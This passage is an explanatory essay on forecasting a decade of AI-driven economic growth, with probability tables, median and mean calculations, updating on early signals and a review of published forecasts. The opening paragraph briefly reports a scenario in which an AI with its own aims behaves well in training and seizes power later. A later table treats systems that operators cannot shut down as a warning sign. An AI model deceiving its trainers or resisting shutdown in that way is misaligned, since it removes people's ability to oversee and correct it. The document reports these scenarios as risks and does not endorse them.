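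The last possibility is collapse or loss of human control. Rapid progress could produce engineered diseases and other new weapons, and a large enough catastrophe would reduce output for decades. If humans lost control, however, production might continue or even speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how an AI system with its own aims could behave well during training and seize power later, and they note that researchers have no agreed solution. Most people could also lose control to a small group. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil, whose rulers need neither taxpayers nor soldiers and can ignore their citizens. Forecasters therefore need to predict who will control output as well as how large it will be.

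### Combining the regimes

The table gives an invented set of probabilities. Each row is a regime and each column is a number of doublings in ten years.

| | 1 doubling | 3 doublings | 6 doublings | 10 doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled by bottlenecks | 15% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Steady but faster | 0 | 15% | 15% | 0 | 30% |
| Hyperbolic, then a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
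| Limited by choice | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Loss of human control | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 25% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 100% |

The bottom row is enough to calculate the forecast. The median is the outcome with half the probability on either side. One doubling has 25% and three doublings bring the total to 55%, so the median is three doublings, or 8 times today's output. The mean weights each level of output by its probability:

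0.25 × 2 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.30 × 64 + 0.15 × 1,024 = 176

The mean and the median differ by a factor of 22, although they come from the same beliefs. About 87% of the mean comes from the 15% chance of ten doublings. If that outcome were twelve doublings instead, the mean would rise to 636 and the median would not change.

The median is the better summary for a reader who wants to know what to expect. The mean is more useful to someone whose gain is proportional to output, such as the owner of a fixed 0.1% share of it. If each doubling of output is worth the same to people, as some economists assume for income, the average number of doublings is the better measure. That average is 4.45 in this forecast, which corresponds to about 22 times today's output.

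A single number is not enough, though, because the median can jump when outcomes are this far apart. Moving six percentage points of probability from three doublings to six would raise the median from 8 to 64 times starting output. A forecaster should also give the chance of passing a few thresholds. With these weights, there is a 75% chance that output at least quadruples, a 45% chance that growth averages 30% or more, and a 15% chance that output rises more than a hundredfold.

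The economy won't double exactly one, three, six or ten times, so a fuller forecast would spread each regime over a range. It should also include collapse, which the table leaves out. A 5% chance of collapse, with the other probabilities scaled down to total 95%, would leave the median at 8 and lower the mean to about 167.

### What to watch in the first years

Early data can change this forecast substantially. Suppose world energy use has doubled by the end of year four. The chance of this might be 10% if the decade contains one doubling, 60% if it contains three, 90% if it contains six and 95% if it contains ten. Multiplying each chance by the original weight for that number of doublings, then rescaling the results to total 100%, gives the new forecast.

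| | 1 doubling | 3 doublings | 6 doublings | 10 doublings | Median output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year four | 25% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 8 times |
| Energy use has doubled | 4% | 29% | 44% | 23% | 64 times |
| It has not doubled | 59% | 31% | 8% | 2% | 2 times |

Forecasters should publish all three rows in year zero. If they wait, they may be tempted to decide after a slow start that they had expected one all along.

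Energy use alone can't show why growth is slow or fast. Other observations help to tell the regimes apart:

| Observation in years one to five | Regime it favours |
|---|---|
| Robots stand idle while pay soars in a few human jobs | Stalled by bottlenecks |
| Robot numbers double at regular intervals | Steady but faster |
| Each doubling is clearly shorter than the last, and payback times fall to months | Hyperbolic, then a ceiling |
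| Factories could expand profitably, but permits or treaties stop them | Limited by choice |
| Operators can't shut down or redirect major systems | Loss of human control |

Doubling times are most useful after the first doubling. In Binder's simulation, growth speeds up sharply between the first and second doublings, even though technology never improves, because the economy is building up the right mix of industries. A forecaster who saw only those two doublings could mistake this for hyperbolic growth.

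MacAskill and Moorhouse quote a related test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff could multiply output 128-fold in a decade, with one doubling over the first four years and another in each of the next six.

### Published pictures of the decade

Several writers have described what such a decade might look like, but they measure different things.

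| Source | What it measures | Picture | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Energy output | Fixed technology, half of GDP invested | 3.5 in ten years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology | A century of progress in a decade | 1.8 in ten years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology | Their conservative scenario for AI research | 5.6 in ten years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Automated factories | Three quarters of factories build more factories | 4 in ten years |
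| Hanson | World output | A million-fold rise soon after yearly doubling begins | 20 in two years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, they calculate that this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in total, which brings more than 300 years' worth. (One passage gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years comes to ten million.)

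A century of progress at the paper's rate of 1.25% a year raises productivity only about 3.5-fold, but institutions would find it very hard to handle within a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Their argument is weakest on how far thinking can replace experiments. They allow for this by raising the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, still far below ten-million-fold. They also report a less favourable version, suggested by Trammell, in which research that can proceed in parallel runs out and the rest has to wait for experiments. Even ten million times the effort then raises progress to only 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration, and this version doesn't allow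 for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under those assumptions.

Their measure also averages across fields. They say there could be a century of progress even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. That may be a fair way to measure progress in knowledge, but output in an economy with bottlenecks depends on the slowest essential fields. A century of progress in a decade is therefore plausible for science as a whole but less certain for production.

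In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how far AI could improve, rather than how fast. They combine better software, better chips and more chips into one measure of effective computing power, which they estimate could rise by a factor of 10^24 using energy on Earth, or 10^33 using all the Sun's output. Software accounts for more than half of the potential improvement on Earth, and their estimate for software depends on a comparison with the human brain. The figures can't be used to predict the size of the economy, because a trillionfold rise in computing power need not increase the number of houses by the same factor.

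Hanson's forecast is the most extreme. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that if the next era began as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. If energy use grew in proportion, it would exceed 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The economy could avoid this only if nearly all its growth came from more efficient computing or took place in space. Hanson expects many workers to be simulated minds, some living entirely in virtual environments, so the forecast isn't strictly impossible, but it far exceeds what anyone has shown to be feasible for physical production.

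In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky uses a longer timescale to argue that today's growth is temporary. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, but the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Growth must eventually slow down, explode and then hit its limits, or end in collapse. Some readers replied that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without more materials, but Karnofsky disputes this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*.

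The argument shows that 2% growth can't last for 10,000 years, but that is little help in forecasting a particular decade. Its limits are also far too high for industry on Earth. Karnofsky calculates that yearly doubling could continue for at most about 250 years before the galaxy ran out of atoms, whereas the Earth would overheat in about ten years.

These accounts were not developed independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been. Binder's series grew out of a project that Karnofsky began, Davidson commented on it, and MacAskill helped write two of the papers.

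### Common errors

- **Using the final growth rate for the whole decade.** An economy that doubles in year ten has probably not doubled in each of the previous nine.

- **Treating a speed limit as a forecast.** A ten-day payback time shows that energy need not prevent rapid doubling. It doesn't show that anyone will build the system.

- **Averaging regimes into a future that none of them predicts.** The illustrative weights average 4.45 doublings, but most of the probability is on outcomes well above or below that.

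- **Counting the same improvement twice.** If output already includes better software, multiplying it by a separate gain in computing efficiency overstates growth.

- **Assuming that a distant ceiling is irrelevant.** At one doubling a year, an economy that uses 3% of its available energy reaches the limit in about five years.

- **Leaving out bad outcomes because they are hard to model.** A forecast that excludes collapse should say so, because readers may otherwise take it as unconditional.

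### Judging the forecast

Errors should be measured in doublings, so that guessing half the true output counts the same as guessing double it. If output turns out to be 16 times today's, a forecast of 8 is wrong by one doubling and a forecast of 176 is wrong by about three and a half. On this measure, a forecaster who reported the mean would do much worse than one who reported the median, even if both had used the same weights.

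A full set of probabilities needs a different score. One common score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the economy doubles three times in the decade, a forecaster who gave that outcome 30% scores −1.2, and one who gave it 3% scores −3.5. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity, which is a good reason to give a few percent to every outcome that physics allows.

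A single decade gives only one result, which can't show whether a forecaster who gave three doublings a 30% chance was more accurate than an equally careful one who gave them 20%. The forecasts for years two and four, the stated reasons for each regime, and the predicted robot numbers and payback times provide more evidence, most of it before the decade ends.
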